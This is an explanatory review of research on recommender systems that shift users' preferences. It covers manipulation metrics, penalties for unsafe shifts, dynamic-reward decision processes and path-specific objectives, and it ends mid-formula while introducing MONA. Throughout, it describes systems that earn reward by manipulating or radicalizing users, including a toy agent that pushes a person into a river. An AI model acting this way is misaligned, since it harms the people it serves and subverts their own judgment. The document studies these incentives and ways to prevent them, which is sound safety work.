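Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a music player they had built. They varied what they told participants about the algorithm while controlling the songs it played. Participants told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants told that it mainly measured listening time. Participants who expected personalized recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who didn't. In a survey afterward, nearly half reported steering the algorithms they normally use, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting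 too much of it.

This could mislead a model of preference change. Suppose a company replaces a recommender that learns from likes with one that learns from listening time, and its users notice. They might go from liking 19 percent of songs to liking 10 percent, even though they enjoy the music as much as before. A model trained on the old records would not predict the drop, and one trained on both periods could wrongly infer a loss of interest. The experiment measured likes and listening time, not choices from a slate, and users of a real platform have to work out how its algorithm learns. The experiment therefore shows that the choice model's assumption can fail, but not how large the resulting error would be.

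Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyzes users who find some content hard to stop consuming. One example is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener decides deliberately whether to start playing something, but impulse determines how long the session lasts. Suppose the singer's songs hold the listener for 30 minutes on average and calm music for 10. An algorithm that maximizes listening time will recommend calm music only if the listener accepts the singer's songs less than a third of the time. A log of this behavior would contain many refusals of a singer the listener loves, and long sessions with music the listener didn't want at work. Shirali also shows that steering the algorithm is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, so the same refusal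 could mean different things for different people.

Users may also respond to changes in their own opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less when their opinions have moved too far from where they began. At each step where the distance exceeds a limit, the user's click probability falls by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2, a probability of 0.8 falls to 0.1 after three such steps. Without clicks, the user's opinion tends to return toward its starting point, though friends who keep following recommendations can still influence it.

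Users like these would violate the choice model in two ways. First, the model assumes that a user always picks something from the slate. Carroll and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say they could fix it by adding the option of choosing nothing. Second, whether a reactive user clicks also depends on the user's original opinion, which the formula would still leave out. A model trained on records of a gentle recommender that pushed few people to their limit would have little evidence of how users resist a more forceful one, so it might overestimate both engagement and the preference shift.

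### Scoring manipulation

In *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022, published in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* in 2024), Zhu, Qin and colleagues ask how much of a recommender's success comes from accurately modeling its users and how much from changing what they choose. They assume that behavior reflects what a user prefers at that moment, and don't try to infer hidden preferences. They count a recommender as manipulative if preferences change during the interaction and the change increases the platform's revenue, whatever the designers intended.

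The Mirror framework first shows each simulated user every item on its own, before any recommendations. A user's initial preference for an item is the probability that they click it in this setting, and the highest-ranked items are the user's favorites. Mirror then collects records using simple recommenders, trains the algorithms under test on those records, and lets the trained algorithms interact with the same users.

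One of its measures, ManiScore, compares a ranked list with an *unbiased ranking*, which puts the same items in order of the user's initial click probabilities. Let C be the click rate and F the share of clicks that go to favorites, with the subscript U for the unbiased ranking and D for the list under test. Then

ManiScore = exp( max[(F_U − F_D)/(F_U + F_D), 0] + max[(C_D − C_U)/(C_D + C_U), 0] ).

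A score of 1 means no measured manipulation. If a list raises the click rate from 20 to 30 percent and lowers the share of favorites from 60 to 40 percent, each term is 0.2 and the score is e^0.4, or about 1.49. Because the formula adds the two terms, a list that raised clicks by the same amount without reducing the share of favorites would still score about 1.22. The score is easier to interpret alongside its two components. The score would also penalize a recommender for introducing someone to a new favorite, because the set of favorites is fixed at the start.

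Zhu and colleagues ran Mirror in four simulated environments, two with hand-written rules and two with user models learned from data. Algorithms that accounted for how items on the same slate affect one another got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks went to users' favorites. One of these algorithms exploited people's tendency to choose an item after seeing a similar but worse one. Algorithms that used a person's recent history caused larger changes in preferences. Zhu and colleagues also trained algorithms on a mix of records from a recommender that followed initial preferences and one that only maximized clicks. The algorithms became more manipulative as the share of manipulative slates in the training data rose. A company that trains a new recommender on its predecessor's logs could therefore unintentionally carry over the earlier system's influence.

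ManiScore requires data on how users would respond to each item in isolation, before seeing any recommendations, which ordinary logs seldom contain. *Trends in the Coerciveness of Amazon Book Recommendations* instead applies a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, meant to capture how hard it is for users to change their preferences, to Amazon data. Barrier-to-Exit rose significantly over time for the users studied. According to the paper, these users may not be representative, and the measure may not capture how hard it is to change one's preferences.

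## Defining and penalizing unwanted shifts

A company that can estimate how a recommender would change its users still has to decide which changes to avoid. Penalizing every change would be too strict, because people's tastes change even without a recommender, and nobody has a complete list of the harmful changes. Carroll and colleagues ask the designer to name a few changes that seem trustworthy, which they call *safe shifts*, and to measure how far a policy's effects depart from them. A large departure is a reason to investigate the policy, but it doesn't prove that the policy harms anyone. Any list of safe shifts will omit some harmless changes, so the method will penalize some safe policies.

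### Valuing choices by other preferences

The measure takes the items a user chooses under a policy and values them twice, first by the preferences the user has under that policy and then by the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. The difference, added up over time, is

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)].

Here xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the policy, uₜ(safe) is the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift, and E is the average over random outcomes. D is large when the chosen items suit the user's preferences under the policy but would not have suited their preferences under the safe shift.

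In the simulated environment from the previous section, an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preferences. Suppose a recommender shifts a user's preferences from 130° to 250°, and the user then picks an item at 250°. The item's value is 1 under the new preferences but −0.5 under the original ones, so this step adds 1.5 to D.

Carroll and colleagues call D a distance, but it compares how well an item suits the old and new preferences, not how far the preferences have moved. If a user moves from 130° to 170° and picks an item at 150°, the item is worth 0.94 under both the old and new preferences, so D is 0. If the same user picks an item at 130°, D is negative because the item suits the old preferences better.

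Carroll and colleagues use two standards for safe shifts. The first, which they call very crude, is the user's initial preferences. The second is how the user's preferences would develop naturally, ideally if the user could see all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substitute the preferences the user would have had under a random recommender, which at least removes the policy's control over what the user sees.

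The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Each distance itself contains the engagement term, so the objective can be rearranged as

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × engagement + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by random-feed preferences.

The experiments weighted the three values equally, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = ⅓. Carroll and colleagues describe the mixture as hedging their bets. They don't know how large the penalty for a preference shift should be, but they think there should be one, whereas ordinary engagement objectives implicitly set it to zero.

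### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored recommenders with full access to the simulated users, so errors in estimating preferences could not affect the results. Engagement here means the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
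| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty got the most engagement but the lowest sum. Adding the penalty produced the highest sum and kept users' preferences closer to both standards.

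This lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company might not. Compared with the unpenalized myopic recommender, which is closer to what platforms have traditionally used, the loss is only about 8 percent. The environment also exaggerates how much engagement a company would lose, because the researchers designed it so that shifting preferences would increase engagement.

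The penalized myopic recommender did better than the unpenalized one on all three values, including engagement. However, Carroll and colleagues describe its behavior as somewhat arbitrary, so the gain in engagement might not recur in another environment.

The sum is weak evidence that the penalty prevents unwanted shifts, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize it. Their high scores show that the training worked. Showing that the objective captures what matters to users would require a measure not used in training, such as users' own later judgments. Carroll and colleagues also compare plots of users' preferences, which look less extreme under the penalized policy, but they judge by eye which pattern is better.

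Of the four recommenders in the table, the penalized long-horizon one ranks first when the three values have equal weight, and it stays first as long as each of the two safe values counts at least 23 percent as much as engagement. If they count less than that, a different recommender ranks first.

### Scores from the learned model

A real company would have to use a learned model of its users to calculate these scores, and probably to train the recommender. Carroll and colleagues tested both uses of such a model for long-horizon recommenders.

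| Recommender trained on | Penalty | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated users | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| The simulated users | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| The learned model | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| The learned model | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Both penalized recommenders rank above both unpenalized ones in the estimates. But the estimates are too high for the unpenalized ones, at 8.91 instead of 6.33 in one case and more than double the true score in the other. As a result, the estimated benefit of the penalty is only about three fifths to two thirds of the real benefit.

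Carroll and colleagues write that the estimates preserve the relative order of the policies. This is true of each penalized recommender and its unpenalized counterpart, but the estimates reverse the order of the two penalized recommenders, whose true scores are close. Comparing the estimates to a fixed threshold would also be risky. If a company rejected every policy with an estimated sum below 7, both unpenalized recommenders would pass even though their true sums are below 7.

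More encouragingly, the penalty still worked when the recommender was trained on an imperfect learned model of the users. When tested on the simulated users themselves, this recommender scored 15.52, nearly as much as the penalized recommender trained on them directly. Its engagement was 14 percent below that of the unpenalized recommender trained on the same model, about half the drop in the first comparison.

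### Problems with the two standards

Valuing items by a user's initial preferences penalizes learning. A beginner cook who joins a video platform may come to enjoy difficult recipes that would have bored or confused them at first. Those recipes are poor recommendations by the initial standard, however much the user now values them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that blindly optimizing this standard would produce a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. The standard also treats as safe any influence that earlier recommenders have already had on users.

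The random feed allows users to change, but it is a questionable model of how they would change naturally. Few people would choose to read or watch random items, and the feed's contents depend on what creators have uploaded. A random feed can also influence people strongly. In Carroll and colleagues' own simulation, it moves users from around 130° toward 80°.

This standard could fail badly in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, where showing a left-wing user a right-wing article makes them more likely to click left-wing ones. Thirty random recommendations would include about ten right-wing articles, which would raise a strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article from 0.40 to about 0.68. The most profitable tampering plan raises it to about 0.72, so a designer who took the random feed as the standard would count nearly all of that polarization as natural.

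Other baselines also have problems. Researchers who study whether platforms amplify certain content often compare a recommender with a reverse-chronological feed, but such a feed favors whoever posts most often. Some compare it with having no platform at all, but that comparison includes the effects of everything else the platform does, such as connecting friends.

Combining two standards protects against the faults of either one only if they roughly agree. The more they disagree about what the user would have wanted, the weaker the penalty becomes. With equal weights, an item's two safe values add up to its match with the sum of the two preference vectors. If the initial and random-feed preferences are 50° apart, this total can reach 1.81, close to the maximum of 2. At 120° apart, it can reach only 1. If they are exact opposites, the two values cancel for every item, and the recommender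 maximizes engagement alone.

### A decision process with changing rewards

The trouble with choosing a standard reflects a more general question. When a person's preferences change, which of them should decide whether the change was good? Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to pose this question precisely. A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

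- a set S of states of the outside world
- a set Θ of *cognitive states*, each covering whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- a set A of actions
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′
- a reward function R_θ for every cognitive state θ, which assigns a value to each action and its outcome.

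An ordinary decision process has one reward function, which determines the best policy. When a recommender can change a person's preferences, the same action can have several values, depending on which version of the person judges it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call the process *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every version the person could become, in which case someone must choose which version's judgment to use.

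Designers must still choose which version of a person counts, even if they follow the common suggestion of treating the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world so that a single reward function covers every case. If the reward at each step comes from the person's cognitive state at that step, the designer has decided that only the current self counts. If it can come from another version of the person, the designer still has to decide which one.

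In the main example, Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to normal. When Bob is normal, he assigns a reward of 10 to doing nothing and −100 to showing conspiracy theories. When he is a conspiracy theorist, he assigns −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing them. In each state, he would apply his current rewards even to times when he is in the other state.

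### Eight ways to decide for Bob

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives. For a normal Bob and a system that acts three times, the total scores are as follows.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
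| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how he changes | 30 | Forbidden |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, counting only the next step | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged reward | The version of Bob the designer considers correct | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Allowed | Forbidden |

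Real-time reward and final reward can both be maximized by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A long-horizon recommender maximizes real-time reward when each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. Over two steps, it would leave Bob alone, since showing him conspiracy theories twice earns −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing earns 20. From three steps on, his later approval outweighs his initial objection. With final reward, one step is enough, because the influence is evaluated using the preferences Bob has after it.

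Beyond the example of Bob, Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a similar result for processes with two reward functions in which the change in the person is permanent and all transitions are deterministic. If the average real-time reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy will change the person.

Real-time reward can favor a policy of influence that a person opposes both before and after it changes them. Suppose the person's original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and the influenced self scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Both selves prefer inaction by the same margin. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self scores everything higher. This outcome is harder to defend than Bob's, which some people may accept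 because he ends up satisfied.

This calculation assumes that a score of 20 from one version of a person means the same as a score of 20 from another. The 2022 penalized objective relies on a similar assumption when it adds values from three sets of preferences. That simulation gives every set of preferences the same scale, but nothing guarantees this for real people.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that Bob's −100 is too small. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should object more strongly the longer the influence would last. Carroll, Foote and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist he becomes could then raise his own scores, and the two selves would keep raising their scores indefinitely to outweigh each other.

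### Objectives that protect Bob and fail others

Five of the eight objectives leave a normal Bob alone whatever the designer believes, and privileged reward does too if the designer sides with the normal Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a system that optimizes initial reward first learns his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy content, and would turn him back if he recovered by chance. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob about his preferences again later may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would give the same answer.

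Optimizing initial reward can even push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. If an AI assistant persuades him to, he will hate the life. The ambitious Derek values being a poet even if he would hate it, so initial reward favors persuading him and then keeping him at it, even though his real-time reward is then −10 per step. Natural shifts reward favors the same actions, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant.

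The natural shifts reward closely resembles the random-feed term in the penalized recommender. Derek's case therefore shows that judging choices by safe preferences doesn't guarantee that a person's actual preferences will stay close to those safe preferences. The penalized objective also includes current engagement, which would account for Derek's unhappiness, but the weights determine whether it would count enough.

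Myopic reward also pushes Derek toward poetry, and it fails in a third example, about clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward than news at first, but it makes users disillusioned, so they give lower rewards afterward. A myopic system shows it to anyone who isn't yet disillusioned. Initial reward and natural shifts reward favor it too, because both are based on the preferences of a user who has never become disillusioned. A system that maximizes real-time reward over a longer horizon avoids clickbait until the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon can therefore remove some incentives to influence users, though it can also create others.

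It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender might choose each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching during the rest of the session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It selects one video at a time, but its prediction depends on what it will recommend afterward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that repeatedly deploying such a system, recording the sessions and updating the predictions is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning procedure. They add that it converges on the best long-horizon policy if the predictions are accurate enough. In practice, prediction errors and changes to the platform would make the convergence less exact.

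Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid unwanted influence in all three examples, and they do so by forbidding nearly all influence. Constrained real-time reward requires the person's cognitive states to develop exactly as they would have without the system, so it would rule out a tutor who makes a student enjoy mathematics.

ParetoUD is less strict in principle. It allows only policies that are *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that every version of the person finds them at least as good as inaction. From these it selects one that is Pareto efficient, so no other policy in the set is better for one version without being worse for another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who is stuck deciding whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all three versions of Taylor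 rank staying stuck last. ParetoUD therefore lets an assistant encourage either career, but it doesn't determine which.

Such agreement may be rare. Bob's normal self objects to any policy that shows him conspiracy theories, so inaction is the only option. A platform with millions of items would struggle to recommend anything that no possible future version of a user would regret.

These examples are small and use invented numbers. They prove that each objective can go wrong or become too cautious, but they don't show how often this would happen on a real platform. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function and how the person changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because even a designer with perfect knowledge would still have to decide whose judgment to follow.

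### The same numbers with the opposite answer

Carroll, Foote and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a better formula could get every case right. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

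Diana's decision process is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. No objective based only on the states, actions, transitions and rewards can produce both results, because its inputs are the same in each case.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, which omits whatever makes exercise different from conspiracy theories, but they doubt that anyone could record all the relevant facts in practice. The difference may lie in whether the conspiracy theories are false, whether Diana agreed to the nudges in advance, or whether the influence bypasses her judgment. Records of clicks and ratings contain little information about any of these. The penalized recommender has the same limitation, because it would treat a shift toward exercise videos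 and an equal shift toward conspiracy videos alike if the values matched.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that there may be no generally correct objective. They are cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. An AI system might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without an agreed definition of the best one.

### Later proposals

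Later work has proposed several sources for the missing information. Some apparent changes in preference may really be changes in belief. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, discusses systems that aim to satisfy *informed preferences*, or what a person would want if they knew more. This would help with Bob if he likes conspiracy theories only because he has come to believe false claims. It would not settle Diana's case, since neither version of her has to be mistaken about anything. The paper calls informed preferences a partial solution because they leave open how to help someone whose informed preferences themselves change, whether through drift, by choice or through a transforming experience.

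*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) observes that a group's preferences may be easier to satisfy when they are less diverse, which could give a system an incentive to make its users more alike. It could do so by changing individuals or by changing who belongs to the group. The penalty in the 2022 experiments addresses only the first, because it compares each user's preferences with what they would otherwise have been. A platform could make its audience more uniform by driving away its more unusual users, without increasing the penalty for anyone who stayed.

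The same paper notes that dynamic-reward processes resemble *reward machines*, which give rewards that depend on the order of events. One of its examples gives a reward only if a person eats dessert after the main course. A designer could perhaps use such a rule to distinguish a nudge that Diana requested beforehand from one she approved of only afterward. None of the eight objectives explicitly makes this distinction.

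*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes letting people set limits on influence directly. The system estimates what would improve a person's well-being and tries to bring it about, but only through policies allowed by the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how their preferences may change. These can govern how far the system may shift the person's preferences or beliefs, whether it may set short-term wants against longer-term values, and whether it may shape what the person comes to care about. Carroll, Foote and colleagues had listed the lack of explicit meta-preferences as a limitation of their own framework.

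Meta-preferences, or people's preferences about their own preferences, could separate the two cases that could not be told apart by the numbers. Diana might say in advance that she wants nudges when she is tired, while Bob might say that he never wants a recommender to change his view of the world. Such limits also don't require an estimate of what a user would have become under a random feed. But the system has to learn the limits from people, and their meta-preferences can change too. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he might approve of the influence that made him one, and the designer must again decide whether to consult him as he was before or after the change. The economist David George has argued that most changes affect people's ordinary preferences but not their meta-preferences. If he is right, meta-preferences are a more stable standard than initial tastes, at least until a recommender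 has an incentive to change them too.

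## Training objectives that ignore the route through preferences

Most of the objectives compared so far require the designer to decide which version of a person should judge a change in that person's preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to avoid this decision in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Their method removes from the training objective any reward, such as extra clicks, that a recommendation would earn by changing a user's preferences. It does not penalize these changes either, and the recommender may still cause them.

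### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of an environment *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning that designers find it hard to specify a reward for it, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action can easily do harm through it. They call the rest *robust*. A user's political beliefs are probably delicate, while the bandwidth that a platform's videos use is probably robust, because the company may know exactly what it wants to pay for it.

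State can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, or it may be unethical for a company to program one. Designers may believe that some outcomes are better without being able to describe them. An agent may be able to alter the mechanism that delivers its reward, so that even a correct reward can't be enforced. The law may forbid the reward, as it might for software rewarded for moving the price of an asset. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences. For users' preferences, the main problem is that nobody can rank them or describe the good ones.

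Removing the incentive to influence delicate state makes a system safe only if that state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. This hypothesis is hard to confirm, because one example of ordinary behavior with a bad result proves that a system is unstable, but proving stability remains an open problem.

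### Scoring a recommendation

The *path-specific objective* scores each possible recommendation as if the user's preferences had developed without it.

1. The designer chooses a default action, such as showing a random item.
2. A model predicts how the user's preferences would develop after the default action.
3. For each candidate recommendation, the model calculates the total reward that would follow if the recommender made it but the user's preferences developed as in step 2.
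4. Training favors the recommendation with the highest total.

If a is the candidate, ā the default and Z(ā) the preferences that would follow the default, the score is

E[U with action a and preferences Z(ā)],

where U is the total reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses Z(a), the preferences that the candidate itself would produce. Z(ā) is the same for every candidate, so no candidate can score higher by changing preferences. In a causal influence diagram, this amounts to deleting the arrows into the user's later preferences from the recommendation and from everything the recommendation affects. No path then runs from the decision through preferences to a reward, which rules out an instrumental control incentive on them.

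In the earlier two-item example, the user clicks A with probability 0.5. They click B with probability 0.4, or 0.8 if they saw B the day before. The table assumes that the recommender will show the better item tomorrow.

| Item shown today | Actual expected clicks | Score if the default is A | Score if the default is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
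| B | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

Long-horizon training on actual clicks favors B. The path-specific objective favors A by 0.1 under either default, because tomorrow's taste is the same in both rows. But a poor default still makes the recommender plan for the wrong tastes. With B as the default, the model predicts 0.8 clicks tomorrow from a user who has seen only A and will actually provide 0.5.

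### The person on the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1, and the episode ends | Reward of 1, and the episode ends |
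| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person lands in the river, for a reward of 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person off the short path and then takes it, for a total of 10. The path-specific objective evaluates this plan as if the person were still on the path. Under that assumption, the short path leads nowhere and the plan scores 0, so an agent with this objective takes the long path and scores 1.

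The agent still responds to where the person is. If the person is already in the river, the short path scores 10, and the agent takes it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested a version that acts at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes barges by accident. To judge the results, they imagined a designer who knew enough to subtract 11 points for barging.

| Agent | Behavior | Average reward | Average with the barging penalty |
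|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random actions | Takes the short path only if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The two averages in the last row differ by 0.53. Each push accounts for 11 points, so this means about one accidental push in 20 episodes. A designer could just add the penalty in a world this small, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write one.

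A recommender that worked like this would cater to a user's new taste no matter how the user acquired it. This helps if friends introduced the user to jazz. But it would also cater to tastes that its own recommendations had accidentally created, and could then reinforce them, as the myopic learner did after it found B by exploring.

### Predicting clicks from an unchanged user

Everitt and colleagues suggested a simpler version of the idea, rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user does not affect this model, so the recommender gets no reward for doing so, but it still gets rewarded for finding posts that the original user would like.

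The prediction must leave out the effects of earlier posts, and ordinary logs can make this difficult. Suppose half the records of B in the two-item example come from people who saw it the day before. B's average click rate in the logs is then 0.6, because those people click at a rate of 0.8 and the others at 0.4. A model that learned this average would rate B above A, so the recommender would still be rewarded for B's influence. Everitt and colleagues propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

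This approach resembles the penalty of Carroll and colleagues, since both use preferences that the recommender has not influenced. But the penalty uses them to evaluate what the changed user chooses, whereas the path-specific objective uses them to predict what the unchanged user would choose. Suppose a user is equally likely to click two videos today, but one of them would also give the user a taste for gambling. The path-specific objective scores the videos equally. The penalty would count against the gambling video if the user later chose items that rank lower under the uninfluenced preferences.

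### Choosing the default

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to estimate how preferences would develop by default. The most principled, in their view, is to simulate the user under a policy the designer trusts. If that is too hard, the designer can write a rule for how preferences tend to develop, or treat them as fixed. The estimate must not depend on the recommendation being scored, even indirectly, because that would bring the incentive back. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, or the usual guarantees that training converges would no longer apply.

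The defaults have the same weaknesses as the standards for safe shifts, but a poor choice of default has different consequences. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, a random feed polarizes users, so a penalty that treats the random feed as natural would leave most of the polarization unpenalized. A path-specific objective with a random default would make the recommender plan for a polarized user, but it would still not reward the recommender for polarizing anyone.

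### The news simulation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in a modified version of Krueger and colleagues' news environment. They treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a news site should not try to change what people like but may win their loyalty through good service. They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds, each for 2,000 steps with 10 recommendations per step.

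The path-specific objective replaced the score that population-based training (PBT) used to rank the networks. One version calculated the score from readers' initial interests. Another used the interests that readers would have developed under random recommendations, and a third calculated the score as if each reader's preference for their favorite topic grew slightly stronger at every step.

All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts compared with ordinary PBT, and the random-recommendation default did slightly better than the other two. The networks stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping slowed learning and drift at first but did worse in the end, as the networks became more accurate and their readers' interests drifted further.

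Removing a reward may be only part of the reason for the slower drift. Scoring networks on initial interests also favors those that keep recommending what readers liked at the start, and in this environment those recommendations affect how interests develop. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

Readers' loyalty shifted about as fast as before. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt intended this, because they had classed loyalty as robust. But the method protects only what the designer has marked as delicate, so a network could still improve its score by attracting the most predictable readers, which is one of the two kinds of shift that Krueger and colleagues wanted to prevent.

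Interests also continued to drift under every version. In the earlier example, a type of reader has an interest of 0.6 in topic A and 0.8 in topic B. Under Krueger and colleagues' update rule, the cosine distance between this type's old and new interests would be about 0.07 after 500 random topics and about 0.12 after 500 showings of B, its favorite. Interests drift this far without any reward for it, so the environment is unstable, and removing the incentive does not prevent the change.

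### Side effects that serve another goal

Some side effects are systematic. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt imagine a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalizing. A recommender that aimed only at today's clicks would show this content every time, so its choices could be the same as those of a system built to radicalize people. In 2020, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* had already raised the possibility that an incentive to control one variable might systematically lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another.

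Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may affect a variable in the same way even when, by the formal definition, there is no instrumental control incentive on it. A designer who has proved that the incentive is absent therefore still has to measure how the recommender affects users.

### Why an experiment is not enough

A company usually cannot calculate a path-specific score from experiments alone, even if it can assign recommendations at random. Suppose a good article makes a reader visit more often. The score should count the additional clicks that those extra visits bring. But the visits also expose the reader to more articles, which changes the reader's interests, and the score should exclude any clicks gained through that change. Measuring the score directly would require a reader who visited more often but whose interests developed as if the visits had not increased,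 and a randomized trial can't produce such a reader.

For effects that span more than a single step, the designer needs further assumptions about cause and effect, or a simulator in which to change one variable while holding another at its default. Carroll and colleagues' learned model of users could be a starting point, but its errors would carry over into the objective.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list other practical difficulties. Designers must decide how to divide a user's mind into variables, and they must be able to observe the delicate ones at least partly, which is hard for beliefs. Although the method doesn't require designers to rank preferences, they must still make an ethical choice about which variables count as delicate, and therefore which kinds of influence a recommender may be rewarded for.

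### Myopic training as an alternative

Myopic training also removes the reward for changing preferences, and it requires neither a causal model of users nor a default action.

An objective that counts only immediate clicks leaves out all later benefits, including those that don't come from changing the user's tastes. Suppose a user clicks item A with probability 0.5 and item C with probability 0.45. Seeing C today raises the chance that the user returns tomorrow from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing any tastes, and the recommender will show A tomorrow. The objective favors showing A today, although showing C would produce more expected clicks over the two days (0.9 instead of 0.8).

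| Item shown today | Immediate clicks | Expected clicks over two days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.90 |

A myopic recommender shows A. A path-specific recommender shows C when loyalty is classed as robust, because it can plan for any benefit that does not come through preferences.

A short horizon is a possible compromise. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, showing a right-wing article to a strong-left user loses clicks, which are recovered only if at least 14 left-wing articles follow. A recommender that counted only the next 10 recommendations would gain nothing by polarizing this user. A sharp cutoff gives later clicks no weight, whereas a discount factor only reduces their weight. But the designer would have to know how soon influencing users produces a net gain in clicks, and the same horizon would not be safe with users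 who changed faster.

Myopic training also fails if something outside it selects for long-run results, as PBT did in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests. Path-specific training can fail in the same way, so a company would have to use the path-specific score whenever it compares recommenders, including in any live test that decides which one to keep.

### Adding foresight through approval

Farquhar later led a team at Google DeepMind that tried to recover some of the foresight that myopic training gives up. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or *MONA*, trains an agent to maximize

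immediate reward + approval

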